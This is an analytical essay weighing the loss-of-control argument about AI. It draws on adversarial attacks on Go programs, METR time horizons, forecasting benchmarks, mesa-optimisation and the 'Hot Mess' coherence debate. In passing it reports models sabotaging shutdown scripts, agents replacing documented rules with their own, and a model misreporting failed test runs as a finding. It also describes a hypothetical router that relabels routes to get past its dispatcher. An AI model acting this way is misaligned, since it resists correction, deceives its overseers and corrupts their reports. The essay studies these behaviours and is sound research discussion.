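Nearly all the new attacks were variations on the ring. People can hardly see the differences between them, and a beginner can quickly learn to defend against them all, but the programs had to learn each variation separately. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only itself has little reason to explore positions it would never create. The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the nine-round version in 81 per cent of games when that version searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096.

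These results weaken the first premise of the loss-of-control argument if it means that machines search better everywhere. They are less useful as reassurance, because the researchers found the weakness by running another machine search against a fixed copy of KataGo, which they could play as often as they liked. People who had to outplay an unfamiliar system once, with something at stake, would have no copy to practise on. For the owner of a delivery firm, a hidden weakness in the router is another way for a route to go wrong, and she can't find it by looking at years of good routes.

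## Planning over long horizons in an unpredictable world

The owner of the delivery firm knows by evening whether the day's routes worked. If she signs a ten-year lease on a second depot, she won't know for years whether that was wise, and it will depend on rivals, fuel prices and where her customers move. A machine that beats every dispatcher at routing might have hardly any advantage over her in choosing the depot. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman base their reply to the loss-of-control argument on this difference.

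### The engineer and the chief executive

Barak and Edelman expect machines to overtake people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and at least parts of science, and they accept for the sake of argument that someone will build an AI that carries out strategies lasting years. They doubt that such a machine would defeat everyone else, because its opponents would be people using what they call short-term AI. These are systems that produce work one can judge on its own merits, such as a program that has to pass its tests or a bridge design that has to carry a given load.

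Their definitions are broad. An agent has a goal if pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation, in hindsight, of what it did. The goal is long-term if it needs planning on the scale of taking over the world, across years and large numbers of other agents. Winning a chess game and picking stocks for next week are short-term by this standard, while setting a company's strategy for the next decade is long-term. On their account, people lose control only if powerful AI systems with long-term goals exist and, in several key fields, these are the only powerful systems, so that a firm or country that kept to short-term systems would fall badly behind. They argue mainly against the second condition.

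Barak and Edelman describe two ways of running a company with AI. In the first, an AI advisor simulates the effects of a decision and explains them in terms of something the managers can measure. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the managers decide. In the second, an AI chief executive picks a whole strategy that has no short justification. Individual steps may not improve any measure, and the benefits arrive only if the company follows the strategy to the end. The board would have to follow it blindly, like a queen sacrifice in chess that can be explained only by an enormous tree of moves and replies. Barak and Edelman see strong evidence that AI is useful for low-level decisions once someone has set the strategy, less evidence for the advisor, and "little to no evidence" for the chief executive.

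The two cases leave out an AI executive that makes better decisions than a person and explains most of them. Barak and Edelman consider a machine with superhuman gut feeling, which they cannot rule out but find no sign of in the successes of deep learning. Their footnote on chess raises a bigger difficulty. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a program could beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the person no longer adds anything. People with AI tools therefore keep up with AI alone only where the person contributes something, so Barak and Edelman need a reason why strategy should differ from chess. They argue that the world is too unpredictable for deep calculation to be worthwhile.

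### How far ahead better information reaches

Suppose a forecast starts with a small measurement error e₀, and the error doubles every d days. After t days it has grown to

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/d)

The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size E. Solving for the time at which that happens gives the forecast horizon:

T = d × log₂(E / e₀)

When errors grow exponentially, the forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. If errors double every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the horizon by 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days.

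| Improvement in measurement | Extra days of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.6 |
| 1,000 times | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 39.9 |
| 1,000,000,000 times | 59.8 |

In some systems, each halving of the initial error may extend the forecast by less than the one before. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could be true of the atmosphere, because errors in small eddies double much faster than errors in large storms. If the first halving adds two days, the next one day, the next half a day and so on, the total gain can never exceed four days, however good the instruments.

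Barak and Edelman describe the same pattern without the formula. Forecast error rises with the horizon until it levels off at the error of a simple rule of thumb, and beyond that point extra skill no longer helps. They quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions that are too easy or hopeless and to work on those in between, "where effort pays off the most".

Despite diminishing returns, better measurement can give a machine a larger advantage than it may seem. If errors double every two days and a person's forecasts last 10 days, a machine that measures a thousand times better can make forecasts that last 30. Neither can usefully forecast day 60, but the machine's advantage can be overwhelming on day 25, which is beyond the person's range and within its own. Nobody has measured how fast errors double in business or politics, and Barak and Edelman say that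 they do not mean chaos in the strict mathematical sense. If errors on some political question double every year instead, the same thousandfold improvement extends forecasts by a decade.

### The Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman draw their evidence about people from cognitive tests that the Swedish army gave to men at enlistment. Dal Bó and colleagues had matched the scores to the men's later occupations. The scores have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 points.

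| Occupation | Mean score | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

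Mayors, members of parliament and chief executives score lower than the professionals, though Barak and Edelman think they make the longer-range decisions. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average, and they do not. Barak and Edelman find it hard to believe, though possible in theory, that companies are wrong to pass over cleverer candidates, because the heads of large firms earn 1.9 million kronor a year, three times what doctors earn.

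The table is weak evidence that information processing is not the key to being a chief executive. Doctors are not in the top 0.1 per cent either, so the same reasoning would show that it is not the key to medicine. Medical schools select applicants by their marks, while people become chief executives by founding a firm, inheriting one or performing well in meetings. The average score in an occupation therefore partly reflects how people get into it. Measuring how much information processing helps chief executives would require comparing the results of higher-scoring and lower-scoring ones in similar firms.

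The executives' scores are evidence against the argument, because they rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.2 to 6.7, and large firms presumably involve longer plans and more people. Heads of large firms score only 0.1 points below lawyers. The table also leaves out engineers, although the argument is about them. And the men in the table differ from one another by a point or two on a test, which is little evidence about a machine that can read every contract the firm has ever signed within hours.

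### Planning without foresight

A planner may be able to succeed over long horizons without predicting far ahead. If errors double every two days, they grow by about 41 per cent in one day. A planner that measures again and revises its plan every morning therefore never has to work with an error more than about 1.41 times that of a fresh measurement, and it can continue this for years. Drivers stay in lane this way without forecasting gusts of wind. The advantage then goes to whoever notices and reacts fastest, which was the machine's strength in Wiener's account. A strategy revised every morning is also very different from the one in the thought experiment, which succeeds only if the board never interferes with it.

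Games with hidden cards and random draws offer a modest test. In Slay the Spire, a video game in which the player builds a deck of cards over a series of fights, early choices matter much later and nobody can foresee the draws. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the game to winning more than 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty. Unlike someone who has signed a ten-year lease, however, a player can start again after a failed run.

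A planner can also make the world more predictable. The delivery firm doesn't need to forecast the price of diesel if it signs a fixed-price contract, or guess when customers are at home if they book a slot. Someone with enough money or influence can do this on a larger scale, by buying a supplier or lobbying for a favourable rule. Much of this depends on persuading people. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion, and give the example of trying to talk a dog out of a bone, but later measurements of AI persuasion are evidence against their view.

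Small advantages can also add up. If one firm's decisions leave it 1 per cent better off than its rival each week, and the gains compound, after ten years it is ahead by a factor of about 177, even though it never planned beyond a week. Barak and Edelman could answer that the rival can buy the same short-term AI. It can, but it keeps up only if its managers accept the machine's suggestions about as fast as the other firm's machine acts on its own, and at that speed the managers are deciding little themselves.

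A reader commenting under the essay objected that an AI needs only one strategy that people cannot match, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every such strategy fails. An argument about likelihoods does not have to meet that standard, but the objection is partly right. Barak and Edelman class hacking as an engineer's skill, in which they expect machines to excel. A machine that broke into enough critical systems in a week would not need to be good at planning for the next decade. To prevent this, they propose that people use short-term AI to build software with mathematically proven security. Whether defenders can do this before attackers get in depends on the short-term skills of both sides, so the unpredictability of the distant future does not settle it.

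Another reader disputed the division of labour itself. Scientists follow programmes that take decades, such as Richard Hamilton's plan for proving the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman completed. Many companies, by contrast, plan for the next quarter, and many politicians plan for the next election.

### What time horizons measure

The best-known measurements of how AI copes with longer work come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR has skilled people do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In its simplest form the curve is

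P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of AI models, the length of task they can complete, had doubled about every seven months for six years and had reached about an hour for the best model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. At that rate, a model would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in about 22 months.

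Succeeding half the time is a low standard for anyone who has to rely on the result. If β is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, and 99 per cent on tasks of about 16 minutes. These figures only illustrate the formula. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

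The horizons are also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discussed an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and had often guessed how long a person would need for them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

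A doubling of the time horizon may not always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The usual assumption held fairly well outside that range, so the recent growth is not an artefact of the flat stretch.

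The larger problem here is that METR's "time horizon" measures how long a task takes a human, not how far into the future a plan reaches or how long it takes to find out whether the plan worked. A program that takes an engineer 27 hours to write can be tested within seconds of being finished. In Barak and Edelman's terms this is short-term work, and it would be even if the program took a year to write. The growth in time horizons confirms their forecast about AI engineers but provides almost no evidence about their forecast for AI executives.

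### Work that someone has to judge

METR's update also includes tasks without an automatic check. Models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR found that agents do substantially worse on software tasks when it scores their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on the tasks that are hard to score.

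The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, consists of real freelance projects. People judge whether a client would find the machine's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time met this standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. This very large gain shows that AI is also improving at work no program can grade. But a client can still judge a finished animation or floor plan the same day.

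The research group Epoch AI gave models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as it would grade its employees' work. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Such an error matters more in a strategy than in a program, because no crash reveals it and the planner carries on from a false conclusion.

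A month later, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

Companies' own records show a similar unevenness. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take two to four hours and handle 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but fail at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such records with horizons extrapolated from METR's data. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizon for the same models is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times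 Google's. He also puts the extrapolated horizon for the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which would therefore be about 12 minutes.

Naam is right that benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones, but the ratio probably exaggerates the gap. Some jobs that employees give an agent are impossible or badly described. If one in five were, no model or person could reach 80 per cent, however long the tasks were.

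### Forecasts and simulated businesses

Barak and Edelman's claim is fundamentally about prediction, so forecasting contests test it more directly than software does. In ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues ask models and people for the probabilities of future events. They grade the answers with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not). A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. In October 2025, the organisers reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, and 0.101 for the best model. If the trend continued, the models would catch up around the end of 2026.

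Human forecasters' lead over models in 2025 fits the view that long calculation helps less in an unpredictable world than it does in chess. If models match the best human forecasters and then stop improving, that would be strong evidence for Barak and Edelman's view. If models keep improving well past that level, even on questions about next year, then the best humans had not reached the limit of what can be foreseen. However, most of the forecasting questions resolve within weeks or months, while the essay is about planning over years.

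Simulated businesses are the closest test of an AI executive. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models run a virtual vending machine for months of simulated time, starting with 500 dollars. The model orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. The best one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of about 2,200 dollars, against about 840 for the one person who tried. But every model had runs that broke down, often after it misread a delivery date, and some of those runs never recovered. Each step in the job is easy, and the failures came from losing track over a long period. Models have become much better at long tasks since early 2025. The simulation is easier than a real market, because its customers follow fixed formulas and no competitor opens nearby.

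### Reinforcement learning over long tasks

Barak and Edelman also gave a technical reason to expect machines to stay weak at long plans. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and receives a reward. Suppose the reward comes only after H steps, and each step has a chance p of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the end, and so of learning anything useful, is

(1 − p)ᴴ

If a model has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing at each step, it completes 100 steps 37 per cent of the time and 1,000 steps 0.004 per cent of the time. Barak and Edelman concluded that the training signal may shrink exponentially with the horizon. They noted that AlphaZero avoided the problem because a game has few legal moves and a program can always return to an earlier position.

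Later work has weakened this claim more than any other in the essay. The formula is right, but p is not fixed. A model that makes fatal mistakes a tenth as often is as likely to get through 1,000 steps as the old one was to get through 100. Today's models have read an enormous amount of text before reinforcement learning starts, so they already know how to do much of each task, and they can often notice a mistake and go back. When Barak and Edelman wrote, reinforcement learning had had little success outside games and other simple settings, but it has since driven much of the progress in mathematics and coding. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* reported that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It linked the faster growth to increased spending on reinforcement learning and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months is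 still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November.

Their claim that computing power may set hard limits on self-improving AI has held up somewhat better. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR saw no strong diminishing returns. This is evidence against a limit in the near future, though a later one remains possible. Outsiders cannot examine the evidence closely because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

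OpenAI's account of its own work still fits the division between engineer and executive. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person up to a few days, while people set the priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. People may keep these decisions because machines are weak at them, or only because the company prefers it that way.

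The only part of the argument about reinforcement learning that still holds is that long-term planning produces too few results to learn from. A developer can give a model a million programming problems and have every answer graded the same day, but a ten-year depot strategy produces one result per decade, and much of that result is due to luck. The developer could train the model on simulated decades instead, but it would then learn what works in the simulator, and someone would have to know enough about the next ten years to build that simulator.

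## Whether trained models pursue an objective consistently

A developer who trains a model by grading it on a million problems gets a model that scores well on similar problems. The loss-of-control argument also assumes that the machine has an objective and keeps searching for ways to achieve it in unfamiliar situations, including when people try to stop it. A model could be excellent at search without behaving this way.

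### Training objective, learned goal and search

Suppose the delivery firm replaces its routing program with a neural network trained on last year's rounds. People often confuse three things when they talk about what such a network is "trying" to do:

- **The training objective** is the score the developer uses to adjust the network, such as driving time on last year's rounds.
- **A learned goal** is whatever the finished network steers towards, if it steers towards anything.
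- **Run-time search** is any comparison of routes that the network carries out each morning before it answers.

The network might produce short routes without comparing any, by following fixed rules it has learned, such as finishing the north side first. Or it might compare thousands of routes and pick the one that uses the ring road least, because roadworks blocked the ring road all last year. In that case it does search, but not for short driving times, and nobody will notice until the roadworks end.

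*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual vocabulary for discussing whether trained models pursue objectives. It reserves "optimiser" for a system that searches internally, using an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. When training produces a model that is itself an optimiser, the paper calls the model a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below", and its goal the mesa-objective.

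Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach the door in a maze, where every door happens to be red. Reaching the door and reaching something red earn the same reward in every training maze. If the agent then enters a maze with a blue door and some red objects, it may head for the door, or it may navigate just as skilfully to a red object. The danger is that the agent remains skilled in the new maze but pursues a goal it was not meant to have. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and produced people who may decide not to have children. They offer the comparison only as an illustration and say it would not survive close scrutiny.

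*Risks from Learned Optimization* says that researchers understand very poorly when training produces mesa-optimisers, and that it assumes, without showing, that a model which searches will have a coherent objective. Today's reasoning models search at run time, in text. AlphaGo's programmers specified that its search should look for a high estimated chance of winning, but nobody specified the standard by which a reasoning model prefers one line of thought to another, so researchers have to infer it.

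*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) evaluated a language model agent that had to reach a goal square on a grid. The researchers compared its moves with the best possible ones, and decoded its internal activations to find how it represented the grid and what it planned for the next few moves. The agent coped when they transformed the grid without making it harder, and when it had to reach an instrumental goal, one needed to reach another goal. But irrelevant objects that looked like goals affected its behaviour, whereas an ideal optimiser would have ignored them.

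### Reward as a training signal

In reinforcement learning, reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to make some actions more likely in some situations. Textbooks usually describe the agent as something that maximises reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that this description confuses what training does to a model with what the model pursues.

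Turner imagines someone who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. During training the robot's computations are about rubbish and bins, so each press strengthens those computations. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no trained tendency to press the button itself. Doing so would also train it to press buttons, and less rubbish would reach the bin. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses to get the reward without finishing the task rather than finish the task without getting the reward. He doesn't expect training to produce such an agent by default.

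Turner argues that training for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because it selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the room, for example, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects.

Turner and Hubinger therefore agree that a model's goal can differ from its training objective. Hubinger and colleagues consider the difference dangerous because nobody chose the resulting goal, while Turner thinks it undermines one familiar disaster scenario, in which a machine seizes control of its own reward. He concludes that developers should stop looking for an objective that is safe to maximise and think about which habits of thought their training reinforces.

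His argument covers only methods that adjust a model directly according to reward, without building a planner that predicts reward. The writer known as Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*. A planner that searches for high predicted reward does pursue reward, because its programmers built it to. Language models are another difficult case because they are trained on text about rewards and reward-seeking machines before reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that he had not analysed this case.

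### The Objective Satisfaction Assumption

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, approach the gap between training and behaviour through statistics. They give the name Objective Satisfaction Assumption to the belief that a trained model is a best possible solution to the problem its developers set, across all the situations it will meet. They argue that the assumption is practically always false, and split the shortfall into three parts:

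shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because a network of a given size cannot represent every possible routing rule. Estimation error arises because the developer has only a sample of the situations the model will face. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best settings for that sample. With invented numbers, the delivery firm's network might look like this:

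| Router | Average round in real use | Added error |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 100 minutes | – |
| Best that this network can represent | 102 minutes | 2 (approximation) |
| Best on last year's rounds | 107 minutes | 5 (estimation) |
| The one training found | 110 minutes | 3 (optimisation) |

Maier and colleagues state that none of the three errors can be negative. The total can't be, but the optimisation error as they define it can. For example, the router that best fits last year's rounds may have memorised last year's roadworks, so one whose training stopped early can do better on this year's roads. The assumption still fails after this correction, because it requires the total error to be exactly zero.

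Maier and colleagues consider estimation error the most serious of the three because it changes the objective the model learns. A model trained only on insects among leaves may learn to treat leaves as a sign of an insect, just as the maze agent may learn to look for red. They argue that this leads to loss of control, because strong optimisation turns gaps between the intended and actual objective into serious failures (a claim about Goodhart's law), and because capable agents acquire instrumental goals, such as staying switched on, that make them resist correction. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

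The small errors contribute little to that conclusion. Spam filters and weather models also fail the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, and they have never resisted human control. The size of an error does not show its direction, and a router that is ten minutes too slow may be slow for a different reason every morning. For people to lose control in the way Maier and colleagues describe, the errors would have to add up to consistent pursuit of a different objective. Their argument also assumes in its first half that training misses its objective, and in its second that the model optimises very effectively. They could answer that staying switched on helps with almost any objective, so training will favour it even if it gets the details of the objective wrong. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the conclusion depend on instrumental goals rather than on the small errors.

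Grace (2022) also argues, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, that a machine's values could differ somewhat from any particular person's without causing a catastrophe, because people's values already differ and one person might reach different conclusions after different periods of reflection. The risk therefore depends on whether training gets close enough. She compares values to faces. A face without a nose looks terrible, but programs that learn faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose.

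Grace makes an exception for a model that hides a different goal during training, since that goal could be arbitrarily far from the intended one. A model with a small average error can also make large errors in rare cases, as KataGo did when it lost to the ring attack.

### Bias, variance and the "hot mess"

If the direction of errors matters so much, one can try to measure whether a model's errors all point the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this by giving a model the same task at least 30 times. Bias is the distance between its average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around their average. Then

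error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / error

where both quantities in the fraction are summed over all the questions. A score of 0 means that the model makes the same mistakes every time, as it would if it consistently pursued a wrong goal. A score of 1 means that its mistakes are all scatter.

Suppose two programs repeatedly estimate the length of a round that actually takes 100 minutes. The old program's estimates average 104 minutes with a variance of 4, and the new program's average 101 with a variance of 3.

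| Program | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| New | 1 | 3 | 4 | 75% |
| New, averaging three runs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The new program makes a fifth of the old one's error, and its estimates scatter slightly less. But its incoherence is nearly four times as high, because its bias fell much more than its variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), and 500 software problems from SWE-bench, which automatic tests could check. The researchers also asked the models safety-related questions, such as about being switched off. On one of these, Sonnet 4 changed its answer between the two options on almost every attempt, although they picked this example for its unusually high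 variance.

Across all the tasks, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent. Instructing models to use a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, but this effect was much smaller than the increase seen in longer attempts.

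Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of questions. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, while the Llama 3 models' errors did not become less coherent on the hardest group.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate an optimiser. The optimiser searched for the lowest point of a four-dimensional, bowl-shaped function that was much steeper in some directions than in others. A conventional algorithm produced 20,000 example paths, and the networks learned to predict its next step. The researchers then let each network take 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks ended closer to the bottom,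 but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The researchers infer that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Variance in this experiment, unlike in the others, measures how much the endpoints differ between paths with different starting points. The networks always produced their most probable output, so a given starting point led to the same path every time. A network that reliably went wrong in one direction when started from the left and in another when started from the right would therefore count as incoherent.

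Averaging several attempts, known as ensembling, reduces incoherence. The researchers collected 320 answers per question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, and bias stayed the same. They note that ensembling is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it cannot undo its actions and try again. But the firm can run its routing software thirty times before the van leaves, so a machine that plans before acting could remove much of its variance, though not its bias.

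Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They don't regard accidents as harmless, and they make an exception for bad goals that developers train into a model by mistake. They split bias into how far the model deviates from its training objective and how far that objective deviates from what people intended. Greater capability should reduce the first kind of bias, along with the variance, but not the second kind, which could then account for most of the error.

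### Objections and later measurements

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that a ratio does not measure the amount of harm. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would be almost perfectly "incoherent" but also extremely capable. He sees no reason to feel assured that such a model would not pursue goals against his interests. He adds that bias can come from a lack of ability. The small transformers missed the bottom of the bowl because they could not follow the path, so their failure is not evidence of what a very capable machine would aim at.

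In the comments under RobertM's post, one of the paper's co-authors replied that a machine whose mistakes vary is safer than one whose mistakes all serve the same unwanted goal. A deceptive machine would consistently produce an outcome people did not want, which the measure would count as bias. This is right in principle, but the measure can detect bias only on the tasks it covers. A model that answered every test question honestly and behaved differently later would show no bias in the tests. The measure also needs a known right answer, so researchers cannot yet apply it to decisions such as the choice of a second depot.

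The same exchange covered a more theoretical argument by Hägele and colleagues, that optimisers of a fixed objective make up a vanishingly small share of all the systems a language model could be. RobertM replied that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, which training achieves anyway. The co-author agreed, and said the point was that developers have to work for every such property. That leaves open whether reliable optimisation or the right goal will come first. The co-author also conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues call the rise in incoherence with longer tasks their most robust finding and describe the effect of intelligence as inconsistent.

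Even the robust finding has more than one explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answer choices look plausible than a short one. Answers from long attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that an agent may lose track of an earlier instruction, fail to look for information it needs, or weigh the information wrongly. The post proposes repeating the relevant instruction just before the decision, which should fix the error if the agent had only lost track. It predicts that losing track would account for most of the measured incoherence, but reports no test.

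Evidence from other long tasks also supports drift. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same tasks across 11 families of leading models. Agents sometimes failed tasks they could do because they gradually drifted from the sequence of tools used in successful runs, rather than because of a single early mistake. On tasks that an agent always failed, its choices varied less because it kept taking the same wrong path.

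Some failures do look like persistence. In an audit of 100 failed attempts by twelve models, *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) found that in 25 per cent the agent replaced a documented rule with one of its own and defended it through repeated submissions. In another 21 per cent, the agent ran a check that displayed the violation but never fixed it. The audit shows consistency within an attempt, whereas Hägele and colleagues measured consistency between attempts. An agent could invent a different rule on each attempt and still stick to it until the end, which would be a problem for anyone who had to stop it.

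The most direct challenge came in October 2026, when Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues argued in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that even a perfectly coherent model can give varying answers, because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference. They cite experiments in which models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down. This resistance largely disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task.

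To exclude both explanations, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or obvious good answers, and asked every model each question 20 times. Another model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If answers divide equally between two positions, the effective number of positions is two. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 and held a single position on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions. They also report that the trend with model size in the raw data from *The Hot Mess of AI* reverses under most conventional measures of consistency.

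Models that researchers had trained on narrow bad behaviour did much worse. One, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked who it was. Another, trained to adopt Hitler's persona, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when users asked who they were as when they asked who it was. Safety researchers use such models as stand-ins for machines with bad goals, so this inconsistency is a problem for their experiments. Some of the models had also lost general ability, which may explain part of the result. Mixing ordinary data into the training restored normal consistency in the two cases where the researchers tried it as a remedy.

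Graham and colleagues designed their test to catch only glaring contradictions, so they don't claim to have proved that leading models are coherent. They used short questions and no tools, so their results don't refute the finding about long tasks. But the results do weaken the case that greater capability makes models less coherent, which was already the least well-supported part of *The Hot Mess of AI*.

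The age of the models also matters, because Hägele and colleagues did their research in summer 2025 and models have since become much better at finishing long tasks. That improvement means total error has fallen, but it does not show whether the remaining failures are scattered or consistent.

### Pseudo-agents

Grace uses the term "pseudo-agents" for machines that push towards particular outcomes without consistently maximising anything. They occupy the large middle ground between perfect optimisers and systems with no coherent aim. Every real agent, including a person, is a pseudo-agent to some degree, because none could compute the best action in every situation. Her spectrum runs from a thermostat to a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, buying research and eventually building a mining empire.

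Her "weak pseudo-agents" are closer to the thermostat. A machine built from a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north" could tidy a house reliably. It would not look for strange new ways to achieve tidiness or try to make itself more consistent. In the delivery firm, a weak pseudo-agent would produce good routes every morning and accept the dispatcher's changes. A system closer to a maximiser might learn that the dispatcher rejects routes past the school, and start describing those routes differently.

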